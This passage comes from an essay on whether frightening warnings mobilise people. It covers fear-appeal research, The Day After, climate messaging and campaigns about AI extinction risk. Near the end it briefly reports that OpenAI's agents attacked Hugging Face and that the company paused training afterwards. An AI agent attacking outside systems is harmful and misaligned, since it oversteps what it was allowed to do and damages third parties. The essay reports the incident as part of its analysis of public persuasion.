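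These figures compare different experiments, which also varied in other ways. Only one of the 84 manuscripts, the small exercise experiment, varied the two kinds of information separately. In 19 comparisons, researchers varied the efficacy information within frightening messages, which is a fairer test. Adding it raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79 standard deviations. Messages that covered only response efficacy did about as well as those that covered both kinds.

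If this holds for AI, a clearer guide to phoning Congress would not help Tomasz much. He would need a reason to believe that testing would prevent a catastrophe and that voters can get the law passed.

People who live with a frightening technology may want to know about protection and prevention more than they want details of the risk. After the Chernobyl accident, some European governments tried to calm their citizens by saying their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations, in which 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40 percent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43 percent wanted to know about prevention and the effects of radiation.

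### The case against frightening people

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that frightening people changes their behaviour only in "specific, rare circumstances", because people who doubt that they can cope become defensive. *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), the printed version of their paper, says that a sound experiment must randomly assign people to a threatening or a non-threatening message, test both messages under high and low efficacy, and measure people's behaviour. Kok and colleagues conclude that the existing evidence does not support positive effects of threatening messages.

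Few experiments meet these conditions. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) looked only at behaviour. According to Bigsby and Albarracín, Peters and colleagues found an average effect of 0.11 across eight comparisons, which could easily be due to chance. In six comparisons, frightening messages did better by 0.31 when efficacy was high than when it was low.

White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, reply that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Both sides expect a warning to work better when people believe in the remedy. They disagree mainly about how much attitudes and intentions reveal about behaviour. The critics are right that a stated intention is a poor substitute for an action. But eight comparisons are too few to show that fear has no effect on behaviour, and the average effect of 0.11 is compatible with a small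 benefit.

More recent research has not settled the question. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. Its participants were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination after a frightening presentation than after a milder one.

Campaigners can't rely on their intuition about what works. In *Reactions to threatening health messages*, people correctly predicted that more threatening booklets would cause more anxiety. They also expected these booklets to make readers think the risk was greater, but in the original experiments the booklets had the opposite effect.

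Researchers have hardly tested the model's most important prediction for AI, which is that people who feel both threatened and helpless will turn away. Bigsby and Albarracín found only eight comparisons in which the message said that the recommended action was both difficult and ineffective. There are probably so few because many researchers consider it unethical to frighten people and then discourage them. The average effect in those eight was still slightly positive (0.17), which is some evidence against a backfire, but they included only 543 people.

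### Do reminders of death make people defensive?

A warning that AI could kill everyone also reminds readers that they will die. According to *terror management theory*, people manage their fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and to a worldview that gives life meaning, such as a religion or love of their country. The theory predicts that a reminder of death will make them defend that worldview more strongly. In the classic experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something harmless, such as watching television. All participants then judge an essay that praises their country and one that criticises it.

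*From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses the theory to argue that most people will dismiss warnings of extinction. That conclusion wouldn't follow even if the theory were right, because people have different worldviews. After reading the warning, an engineer who believes in technological progress might hold that belief more firmly, while someone who already distrusts technology companies might become more hostile to them and more receptive to the campaign.

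The theory itself has also done badly in large replications. An earlier meta-analysis had put the average effect of death reminders at 0.82, very large for social psychology. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues) repeated a classic 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. Some laboratories had advice from the original researchers, in case a lack of expertise had caused earlier failures. The overall effect was 0.07, with an interval from -0.03 to 0.17, and the advice made no detectable difference.

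The choice of analysis can affect the result, so another team reanalysed the project's data in many different ways. Most of these analyses gave evidence against the effect, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more experiments, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, that also failed to find it.

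Selective publication may explain why the older results looked so strong. The blog Replication Index points out that hardly any of the published effects are below zero. If the true effect were small, many small studies would have found effects below zero by chance, so some disappointing results have probably gone unpublished. Some psychologists still trust the effect because their own laboratories have found it repeatedly.

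*Registered Replication Report* (Rife et al., 2025) supported one part of the theory in a study of 3,447 people in 11 countries. It found that reminders of death bring thoughts of death to mind, especially immediately afterwards. But people can think about death without becoming more patriotic or dismissing what they have just read.

The research on fear appeals gives terror management theory no more support. In 89 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples, the message explicitly mentioned death. The theory predicts that mentioning death will make people less willing to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning. This prediction failed, as did two others. The theory is therefore a weak reason for campaigners to avoid talking about everyone dying, though they may have other good reasons.

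### When no one can protect themselves alone

In most of this research, the recommended action protects the person who takes it. Sunscreen lowers your risk of skin cancer even if nobody else wears it. No comparable protection exists against an AI catastrophe, since someone who refuses to use AI or moves to a remote island would be in about as much danger as everyone else. Reducing the danger requires working with other people, mostly through politics. The important factor is therefore *collective efficacy*, the belief that a group can achieve something by acting together.

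Collective efficacy depends on more beliefs than the decision to wear sunscreen does. Besides thinking that she can make the call, Irene has to believe that enough other people will act, that Congress will respond, that companies and other countries will follow the rules, and that the rules will reduce the danger. If she gives each of these four a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, the chance of all four is about 24 percent. Even if a campaign makes her confident about three of them, doubt about the fourth can still keep her from acting.

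That 24 percent is the chance that the campaign succeeds, and her own call would hardly change it. If she became very confident of success, she might decide the campaign would win without her. People do vote and march despite this, perhaps out of duty or because their friends are going, but the model of threat and efficacy largely leaves out such motives. Roniger's hopeful article seems to have increased support for an AI agency by convincing readers that regulation would work, but supporting an agency takes no effort.

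Avoidance also does the individual less harm here than it does with health risks. A smoker who refuses to think about cancer is more likely to die of it, whereas Tomasz is about as safe after throwing the leaflet away as before, and he may sleep better. In Witte's model, his reaction counts as a failure to deal with the danger, but it may be sensible from his point of view, and he may even be right that his call wouldn't matter. However, if many people reason as he does, the campaign fails.

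Anger can lead to avoidance or to action, depending on its target. Anger at the person who wrote a warning about AI helps a reader dismiss the warning, while anger at an AI company might bring the same reader to a demonstration. Witte says that people who live next to a nuclear reactor may cope with their fear by protesting angrily, and counts this as a defensive reaction, like denial. But protesters sometimes get a reactor closed, and protest is one of the few things ordinary people can do about AI. A researcher who counted both kinds of anger as defensive would group activists with people in denial.

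The advice from health campaigns that applies best to AI is to recommend a specific measure and explain why it would reduce the danger. This is harder to do honestly, because nobody knows that a testing law would prevent an AI catastrophe in the way doctors know that a vaccine prevents tetanus. Campaigners can explain how testing might reveal a dangerous system before its release, and admit that it might not. If they promise more, they may persuade people for a while, but some of those people may relax once the law passes.

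Fear is probably also better at prompting a one-time action, such as a phone call or a vote, than at keeping people involved in a movement for years.

The finding that fear has some effect even without a stated remedy is much less likely to carry over to AI. Witte notes that people who get no information about efficacy fall back on their experience and existing beliefs. Smokers already know that quitting would help, so a warning can leave that out. Someone who hears about human extinction from AI for the first time probably has no such belief, and may conclude, as Ron Theusch did, that there is nothing they can do.

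The size of the effect may not carry over to AI either. About 80 percent of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were about health. Warnings about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, but in the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, the closest topics to AI, the average was only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear differences between topics, so the low figure may partly reflect which experiments Bigsby and Albarracín included. If the figure is right, the average person who received such a warning scored higher than only about 52 percent of the comparison group.

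## What did imagining nuclear war and climate disaster do?

Like an AI catastrophe, nuclear war and climate change are dangers that nobody can escape alone. Campaigners have asked people to imagine both for decades, and researchers have surveyed audiences of some of the most vivid depictions.

### Half the country watches Kansas burn

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the countryside around it. A farming family is preparing for a wedding when the missiles strike. The groom burns to death, the bride dies of radiation poisoning, and squatters kill her father. According to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), about 100 million people watched the film.

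Almost everyone expected the film to have a powerful effect. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". Supporters of a nuclear freeze, which would stop the United States and the Soviet Union from adding to their nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties to recruit members. Conservatives predicted hysteria, and some psychiatrists advised against watching it alone.

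The expected panic did not happen. Some viewers left the room during the attack scene, and one in Houston nearly passed out, but the hotlines for distraught viewers received few calls. Overpeck notes that many news stories led with the most upset viewers even when reporters had found just as many calm ones. Anyone who relied on the headlines would have overestimated how frightened people were.

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of the film *The Day After* and questioned the same people again afterwards. The second time, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say that they would do something to oppose nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

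On average, people felt both more helpless and more willing to act, which doesn't fit neatly with the idea that imagining a catastrophe motivates people or that it overwhelms them. Perhaps some viewers despaired while others resolved to join a campaign. A person can also feel that protest is probably useless and still feel obliged to take part.

It is hard to know how much of the change the film caused, because people who hadn't watched it changed too. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute part of the effect to the public controversy around the broadcast. The Soviet walkout from arms talks in Geneva three days later may also have contributed. Comparing viewers with non-viewers doesn't fully solve the problem, because people chose whether to watch. The thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that people who felt they had more control over political events were more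 likely to watch the film, and that watching it had no effect.

### More thought, but no change of policy

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies of how people respond to the threat of nuclear war, many of them about this film. The clearest effect of the broadcast was that people spent more time thinking about nuclear war, whether or not they had seen the film, but this faded after several weeks. Their emotional reactions lasted at least two weeks.

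Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, whose results Fiske includes, found that people thought more about nuclear war if they had also read about it in newspapers or discussed it with others. Less educated viewers were especially likely to think and worry more. People also came to expect less food, worse medical care and less chance of rebuilding the country after an attack.

About a dozen studies looked for changes in people's views on nuclear policy, including arms control and defence spending, and found none. They tested students, local residents and national samples, from minutes to months after the broadcast. Some people rang an anti-nuclear phone line or contacted campaign groups, but mainly to get information.

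Fiske explains this with a general finding about salience, that thinking more about an issue tends to strengthen people's existing reactions to it. Overpeck describes two families who illustrate this. The Bartons supported a freeze and thought the film was a slap in the face for complacent people. The Levys supported nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, and thought the film was propaganda. The families agreed about the film's message, and neither changed its mind.

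One researcher expected the film to discourage action because it frightened people without showing them a clear way to remove the danger, much as the model of threat and efficacy would predict. Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, tested 63 students before and after they watched it. These students became more negative about nuclear weapons, while students who hadn't watched became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. This result is the opposite of a backfire, but most similar studies did not find this difference.

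The evidence also conflicts on perceived efficacy, which may matter most for action. Fiske reports that the film had essentially no effect on people's belief in their own political influence, while Schofield and Pavelchak found that this belief weakened. If Schofield and Pavelchak are right, a warning can increase people's intention to act while weakening a belief that would help them follow through.

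### Did the film change Reagan's mind?

People who want to warn the public about AI sometimes cite *The Day After* as proof that a frightening story can change history. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which is otherwise sceptical about warnings of extinction, says the film affected public opinion and policy.

*The Day After* did little to change public opinion about nuclear policy. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening it aired. They found that it neither transformed views about nuclear arms nor started a new anti-nuclear movement. In GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), even David Craig, who has argued that the film influenced President Ronald Reagan, called the change in public opinion a "nominal shift".

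Nearly eight in ten Americans already wanted a freeze, so support had little room to rise. The lack of change is therefore weaker evidence against the idea that vivid images persuade. But high initial support for a freeze doesn't explain why attitudes to defence spending also stayed the same.

The only change that surprised Crossen and colleagues was that people became more supportive of Reagan, whose policies the film's director had hoped to discredit. The government's response may have contributed. Immediately after the film, Secretary of State George Shultz told viewers that it showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that America kept nuclear weapons to prevent their use. A viewer horrified by the film could therefore conclude that the country needed either fewer missiles or more of them. Warnings about AI have the same problem, because someone who vividly imagines a hostile superintelligence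 might support a pause or might want their own country to build it first.

The claim about Reagan is harder to judge. He watched the film at Camp David about a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, connects the film with Reagan's later turn towards arms control, which historians call the Reagan reversal. Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. He still put new missiles in Europe and sped up research into the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned missile shield better known as Star Wars.

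The treaty that people usually credit to the film came four years later, in 1987. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the Soviet Union. Reagan also had another reason to fear an accidental war, because in November 1983 the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. His diary is good evidence that the film affected his feelings, but nobody can say what he would have done if he hadn't seen it.

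Even if the film did influence Reagan, that wouldn't show that it could influence most viewers in the same way. A president who pictures a nuclear war can change the country's policy, over which most viewers have little influence beyond their own vote.

### Were people numb, or did they have other things to think about?

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, told WYSU (2023) that after extreme trauma people either "close down or open out". He called the closing down psychic numbing, and came to believe that people who had never been near a bomb did something similar. In Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he says that part of the mind recognises that a nuclear holocaust is possible, but numbing keeps that knowledge at a distance.

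Lifton thought governments and experts encouraged this. His *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* (1987) describes a 1956 report by an American panel, which included psychiatrists, on how the public would cope with the threat of annihilation. The panel recommended calm discussion with fewer images of disaster, because it worried that people who became too aware of annihilation would want to avoid nuclear war no matter what and would stop supporting policies that risked it.

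Lifton listed several illusions that kept people calm about nuclear war, such as the belief that shelters or evacuation plans would save them. He wanted people to face terrible images because he thought that imagining a world with nobody left could make them rebel against that outcome and work to prevent it.

Fiske offers a less dramatic explanation. She compares the average American to a friend with cancer who has a one in three chance of dying from it. The friend understands the diagnosis but thinks she can't change the odds, so she seldom worries and gets on with her life. Some people call her brave, and others say she is in denial.

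People in the surveys that Fiske (1987) reviewed in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* expected a nuclear war to be horrific and didn't expect to survive it. In a Pittsburgh sample, they put the chance of one in their lifetimes at about a third on average. Yet most people rarely worried about it, and hardly any wrote to a politician, joined a group or signed a petition. Fiske argues that this isn't surprising, because people respond to most political issues this way. Doing nothing also isn't irrational if they are right that their own protest would make no difference.

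The people who did act disagreed about what action could achieve. Anti-nuclear activists thought citizens could prevent a war. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought they couldn't prevent a war but could live through it.

| | Thinks about nuclear war | Can citizens prevent it? | Can people survive it? | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical American | Seldom | No | No | Nothing |
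| Anti-nuclear activist | Often | Yes | No | Campaigns |
| Survivalist | Probably often | No | Yes | Stores food, builds a shelter |

Activists also had more concrete mental pictures of nuclear war, including screaming people and burning buildings. Most other people described it in abstract terms such as "utter destruction". Vivid images may lead people to activism, or activists may get the images from what they see and hear at anti-nuclear meetings. The direction of cause is also unclear for efficacy, since taking part in a campaign may convince people that campaigns work.

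Lifton and Fiske disagree about whether calm people are hiding fear. Surveys alone can't settle this, because a numbed person and an unworried person would both report little worry. Some therapists found deep fear, but their patients were not typical of the public. Fiske wanted researchers to interview a representative sample in depth, which apparently nobody had done. She also warned that researchers who were very worried about nuclear war could too easily assume that everyone else must be worried underneath.

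The two explanations suggest different ways to get people to act. If people are numb, campaigners should help them feel the fear they are suppressing. If people seldom think about the danger and see no useful way to respond, it would be better to keep it in the news and show them an effective way to respond.

### Workshops for despair

Joanna Macy, a scholar of religion and a Buddhist, based a method on the idea that people suppress their fear. Macy (1979) argued that public apathy comes partly from dread, and that protesters' warnings may numb people further.

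In *Joanna Macey interviewed by John Rowan*, Macey recalls weeping on a train in Boston in 1977 after a day of talks and films about threats to human survival. She already knew the facts, but together they broke through her defences. For weeks afterwards, she wondered how to live with that knowledge without going numb or berserk. She kept it from the people she loved to avoid burdening them. When she told colleagues, they tried to cheer her up, which she found intolerable.

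More than a year later, she chaired a week-long seminar for academics on the survival of the planet. She began by asking everyone to introduce themselves with an image of how the global crisis had affected them that year. The participants became much closer, laughed a lot and went on meeting into the night. They named the process "despair work", after the grief work that bereaved people do.

Macy's later workshops opened the same way. Participants said aloud what they felt about the state of the world, without anybody calling them morbid or trying to comfort them. They also did breathing exercises to help them live with painful news. She wanted them to see their pain as a sign of how much they cared about others, and so as a reason to act with those people. *The Day After* inspired a similar project, in which a group called the Day Before planned a hundred community forums to turn despair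 into political energy.

According to Work That Reconnects' *From Despair to Empowerment*, many thousands of people took part in the workshops. Macy said that most felt better able to deal with the problems that distressed them, and that some could read newspapers again while others started organisations. But Macy invented the method, her account has no comparison group, and people who sign up for a workshop on despair probably care about the issue already. If the workshops did help people to act, that may have been because they met others who wanted to do something, whereas the party exercise on LessWrong leaves the reader with nobody to talk to.

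### Frightening films and pictures about the climate

*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film, shows global warming causing a sudden ice age. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed American adults soon after its release and compared 139 who had seen it with 390 who hadn't. Viewers were more worried about global warming, thought its effects were more likely, and were more willing to take personal and political action. He controlled for differences such as political views, but people who already cared about the climate may still have been more likely to see the film.

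In a British study, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema audiences before and after the film. They too found that concern and motivation increased, but viewers came out thinking extreme events from climate change were less likely, perhaps because the film was so far-fetched. An implausible film about AI catastrophe could likewise increase worry while making the danger seem less real.

*"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, drew on two British studies of how people respond to images of climate change. Frightening images, such as drought and starving people, caught attention and made climate change seem important, but they also tended to make it seem remote and make people feel helpless. Images connected with everyday life engaged people better. One of the studies relied on long discussions with a few dozen people, so it is better evidence of what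 such pictures can do than of how many people they affect.

### An experiment in 63 countries

The largest test of climate messages was a 2024 experiment led by Madalina Vlasceanu, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Researchers randomly assigned people to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group, which read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. One intervention presented frightening facts about climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. Another asked people to write a letter to a child they were close to, describing what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. The child would read it as an adult.

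The researchers then measured four outcomes. For the last, participants could do a dull task, searching pages of numbers for those that fitted a rule. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant completed.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Increase over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer in time and place | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing to a future adult | 2.6% |
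| Willingness to share climate information | Frightening facts | 12.1% |
| Effort to plant trees | None | None, and several interventions reduced it |

The frightening message increased people's stated willingness to share information on social media by far the most, but it reduced the number of trees they earned. A study that measured only sharing would have missed the second effect. Sharing takes a few seconds and passes the problem on to others, while the tree task takes concentration. Fear may have made people want to tell someone and then get away from the subject. A more mundane explanation is that people who had already spent several minutes on a message had less patience for pages of numbers.

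The letter increased policy support by only 2.6 percent, but that could matter in a close vote. It also shows that people can imagine the future without picturing a disaster. The writer thinks about a particular person who will live in that future and about what they themselves are doing now. Something similar might work for AI, though a short exercise about the climate is weak evidence for that.

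The interventions mainly affected people who were not sceptical about climate change, and campaigners find sceptics the hardest to reach.

### Does climate anxiety lead to action?

These experiments measured brief reactions, but many young people live with fear about the climate. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45 percent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Three-quarters found the future frightening. People who thought their government was failing to respond tended to be more distressed.

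Respondents reported how their feelings affected them but weren't diagnosed, so the survey doesn't show that 45 percent had an anxiety disorder. It also can't separate the effects of imagining disaster from those of living through floods and heatwaves.

Charles Ogunbode and colleagues studied whether people with more climate anxiety also take more action, using data from 12,246 people in 32 countries. Climate anxiety was associated with worse mental wellbeing in 31 countries, with environmentally friendly behaviour in 24, and with activism such as protests in only 12. If anxiety was the cause, it harmed wellbeing in more countries than it increased activism.

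Anxiety may not have led people to activism. Activists read a lot of bad news, which could make them anxious, and people who are already unhappy may worry more about everything. The link between anxiety and activism also differs between countries, perhaps because anxious people may have no way to act on the feeling where protest is dangerous or seems pointless.

### How far do these precedents apply to AI?

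*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives a reason nuclear campaigners had an easier job. In 1983 many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, and everyone could see photographs of Hiroshima. Climate campaigners can point to burned towns and melting glaciers. An AI takeover has no precedent, so people have no photographs or memories to help them picture it.

The nuclear studies suggest that this difference, though real, may matter less than one would expect. Most Americans pictured nuclear war in vague terms even though Hiroshima had happened. A 1970 documentary with real footage of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also had much the same effects as the film about an invented attack on Kansas. Both films made people think more about nuclear war and strengthened their feelings, but neither changed their views on policy.

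The lack of a precedent probably affects whether people believe an AI catastrophe could happen more than how they feel when they imagine one. The Bartons and the Levys disagreed about how to prevent a nuclear war, but nobody in Kansas doubted that missiles existed or that they could destroy a city. Someone who watches a film about an AI takeover can be terrified for two hours and still think it could never happen. A campaigner may have to convince that person that the danger is possible before arguing about the right policy.

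The size of the audience matters too. Half of American adults watched the film on the same evening, and even people who missed it heard about it for weeks. Much of the film's effect seems to have come from that shared attention. Someone who pictures an AI catastrophe alone gets the frightening images without the national conversation that followed the film.

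## Do warnings of catastrophe mobilise people on AI?

In September 2026, posts warning about AI by Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, passed 100 million views within days. That number is comparable to the audience of *The Day After*, although one person can account for several views. The warning was hard to miss, but mobilising people means getting them to act together. Less than a year earlier, four specialists in communication and policy had argued that warnings of extinction were unlikely to do that.

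### The case for talking about jobs and children

The lead author of *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach, works at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to interest the public in AI risks. He and his colleagues take extinction seriously and object only to using it as a message. They reason roughly as follows:

1. Most people favour strong rules for AI but rank the subject well below other problems.
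2. When voters don't rank an issue highly, lobbyists and political leaders mostly decide what happens.
3. Campaigners therefore need to raise the salience of AI, and three years of prominent warnings about extinction haven't done so.
4. People do respond to harm that they can imagine happening to their own family.
5. Campaigners should start with that harm, and use the public pressure to win laws that also guard against catastrophe.

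Part of the evidence comes from Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when hundreds of experts and executives signed a statement on the danger, but were rare even then. An international summit on AI safety that November had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot.

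Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that people avoid reminders of death, an idea from terror management theory that has done badly in replications. The second is that people underestimate anything that keeps doubling. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. Most people expect far less, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself sounds absurd to them. The third is that people engage more with information that relates to their own lives, and no superintelligence has killed anyone they know. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experiment testing these explanations on AI.

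### Ranking 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, forces people to choose between messages. Someone rating messages one at a time can call all 18 very important, which doesn't help a campaigner decide which to use. The simplest score is the percentage of viewers who pick a message as most compelling minus the percentage who pick it as least compelling. A message with 40 percent and 15 percent scores +25, and one picked equally often as most and least compelling scores zero.

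Jobs were the highest-scoring topic, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk came last. Frightening statements about jobs and children also did better than emotional storytelling or appeals to what experts or other people think.

This result is striking because 53 percent of American adults said in a Yahoo News survey that same month that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Like Ruth, many people apparently accept the claim but don't find it a compelling reason to act.

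### What the ranking can't show

The scores are relative, so some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. A low score for a message about extinction means that people prefer other messages when they see them side by side, which rarely happens outside a survey. It doesn't show that the message puts people off or does worse than saying nothing.

Three short messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner might say about extinction, and one bad message can lower a theme's average considerably. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because of a single message about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Other messages about extinction might also have scored higher, though they would have needed to score much higher to do well.

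The result for weapons of mass destruction counts against one of the paper's explanations, that some messages did badly because they reminded people of death. Messages about these weapons also concern mass death, so they should have done badly too, but they ranked in the middle. A likelier explanation for the difference is that people already believe these weapons are real and know what they do.

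*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group, but its own breakdown shows the theme coming fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Many recruits to past protest movements have been young adults, so a campaigner might care more about their responses than about the average.

Average responses are a poor guide to activism because movements depend on small minorities. Suppose 3 percent of people find extinction so alarming that they would give up their weekends to prevent it, and everyone else finds it the least compelling of the messages tested. Extinction would rank last by a wide margin, but 3 percent of American adults is about eight million people, far more than any campaign on AI has attracted. Trippenbach and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that warnings of mortal danger moved the people who already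 work on AI safety, whom they consider unusual.

The biggest gap is between finding a message compelling and acting on it. The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, but they recorded only choices on a screen. Their focus groups give a reason to doubt that compelling messages about jobs would lead to political action. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Workers can at least try to escape redundancy alone by learning a trade that AI can't do yet, which wouldn't protect them from extinction.

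A campaign group could test this quite cheaply. It could send half its new contacts, chosen at random, a letter about jobs and the other half a letter about extinction. Both letters would ask people to phone Congress in support of the same law, and the group could then compare how many calls each half made.

### Could a popular message win the wrong law?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want an international agreement that stops anyone from building AI smarter than people. In a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urged people who fear extinction to say so plainly, even if they work in policy. A message about jobs may persuade the government to act without bringing such an agreement closer, because the government may respond with policies about jobs.

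| What voters worry about | A measure that might satisfy them | Would it reduce the risk of extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Retraining and unemployment pay | No |
| Chatbots that harm children | Age limits | No |
| Chatbots that harm children | Safety tests before release, checked by independent auditors | Perhaps, if testers also look for dangerous abilities |
| Data centres that raise electricity bills | A local ban on building them | A little, unless companies build elsewhere |
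| Extinction | An international halt to the most powerful AI | Yes, if countries comply |

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that pressure over everyday harms from AI could produce testing, audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which could later help to control more dangerous systems. Environmental policy grew in a similar way, out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. But the paper acknowledges that such campaigns could achieve only age limits or symbolic bans, which might calm the public without giving the government any power over the most capable systems.

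The disagreement is therefore partly about what would prevent a catastrophe. Someone who thinks testing and audits would be enough can reasonably campaign about harm to children, because the same law could protect children and prevent a catastrophe. That campaign wouldn't work for someone who thinks only a worldwide halt would be enough, since no plausible worry about chatbots would lead parents to demand one. Messages about extinction can also lead to a weak law, because frightened voters who want the government to "do something" may accept a new agency with no power to stop anything.

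Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about extinction and warning about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction hardly affected how people rated present harms. In the CBS News survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. People who join a campaign because they fear for their jobs may be more open than most to arguments about losing control of AI, though the survey can't show that one worry leads to the other.

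### When is it fair to frighten people?

Raising concern is worthwhile only if people come to understand something true. All this testing is based on the assumption that more concern is better, so a campaigner who doubled public concern with an invented story would count as a success. Even someone who is certain the danger is real should care whether the story is true, because people who are frightened for the wrong reasons tend to support the wrong remedies, and may stop listening once they find out the story was false.

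A warning can frighten people without manipulating them. A doctor who tells a patient that a lump may be cancer will cause fear, but would be wrong to hide the news to prevent that fear. Causing it is fair because the patient needs the information and the doctor will also say how likely cancer is and what to do next. A warning about AI can meet the same standard if the speaker believes it, gives the reasons, says how uncertain they are, and doesn't rely on the audience misunderstanding it.

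The effect of a warning depends heavily on details that get lost as it spreads. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to International Business Times, he also told CNN that current models were not intelligent enough to cause extinction. Someone who saw only the post might have concluded that the chatbot on their phone was an imminent threat. "Could" can also mean anything from one chance in a thousand to near certainty. Hubinger's reply was more informative because it included a figure, which readers could compare with other estimates.

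*From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends vivid stories of everyday harm, such as Adam Raine's death, for raising salience, however common the harm is. It also explains that such stories lead people to think these deaths are more common than they may be. Raine's death is real and important, and there is nothing wrong with telling people about it, but a campaigner who counts on listeners overestimating how often such deaths happen is using their mistake. Saying that nobody knows how common these cases are would make the message more honest and probably a little weaker.

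A campaigner who fears extinction but talks to voters only about jobs may say nothing false, yet voters might still feel used when they learn what motivated the campaign. The paper's plan doesn't require concealment, since a speaker can say openly that she worries about both and thinks the same law would help with both.

Reassurance can also mislead people. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose their words in the press to sound sensible. If that is true, they have left the public calmer than they are and without the information to judge whether that calm is justified.

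### What have worried people done?

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI helps to build better AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the tools were for slowing down if that ever became necessary. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison (2026) puts the number of signatures at 1,324.

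The people who signed know far more about AI than the public does, so their concern carries some weight. But most of them gave up little by signing. SmarterX reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially backed the letter. A company that wants to slow down but fears losing to its rivals also benefits if the government slows everyone at once. People may therefore have signed out of dread, commercial interest or both.

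The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause training. Altman had warned publicly in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. If his account is right, a real incident gave him a feeling that more than a decade of believing in the danger had not. But the attack was embarrassing and possibly unlawful, which gave him other reasons to pause training and to appear deeply affected.

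Coxon gave up more by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although he kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. At first he had decided only to leave, because he felt he could no longer take part. That would have been a kind of withdrawal, but publishing his reasons made it a political act.

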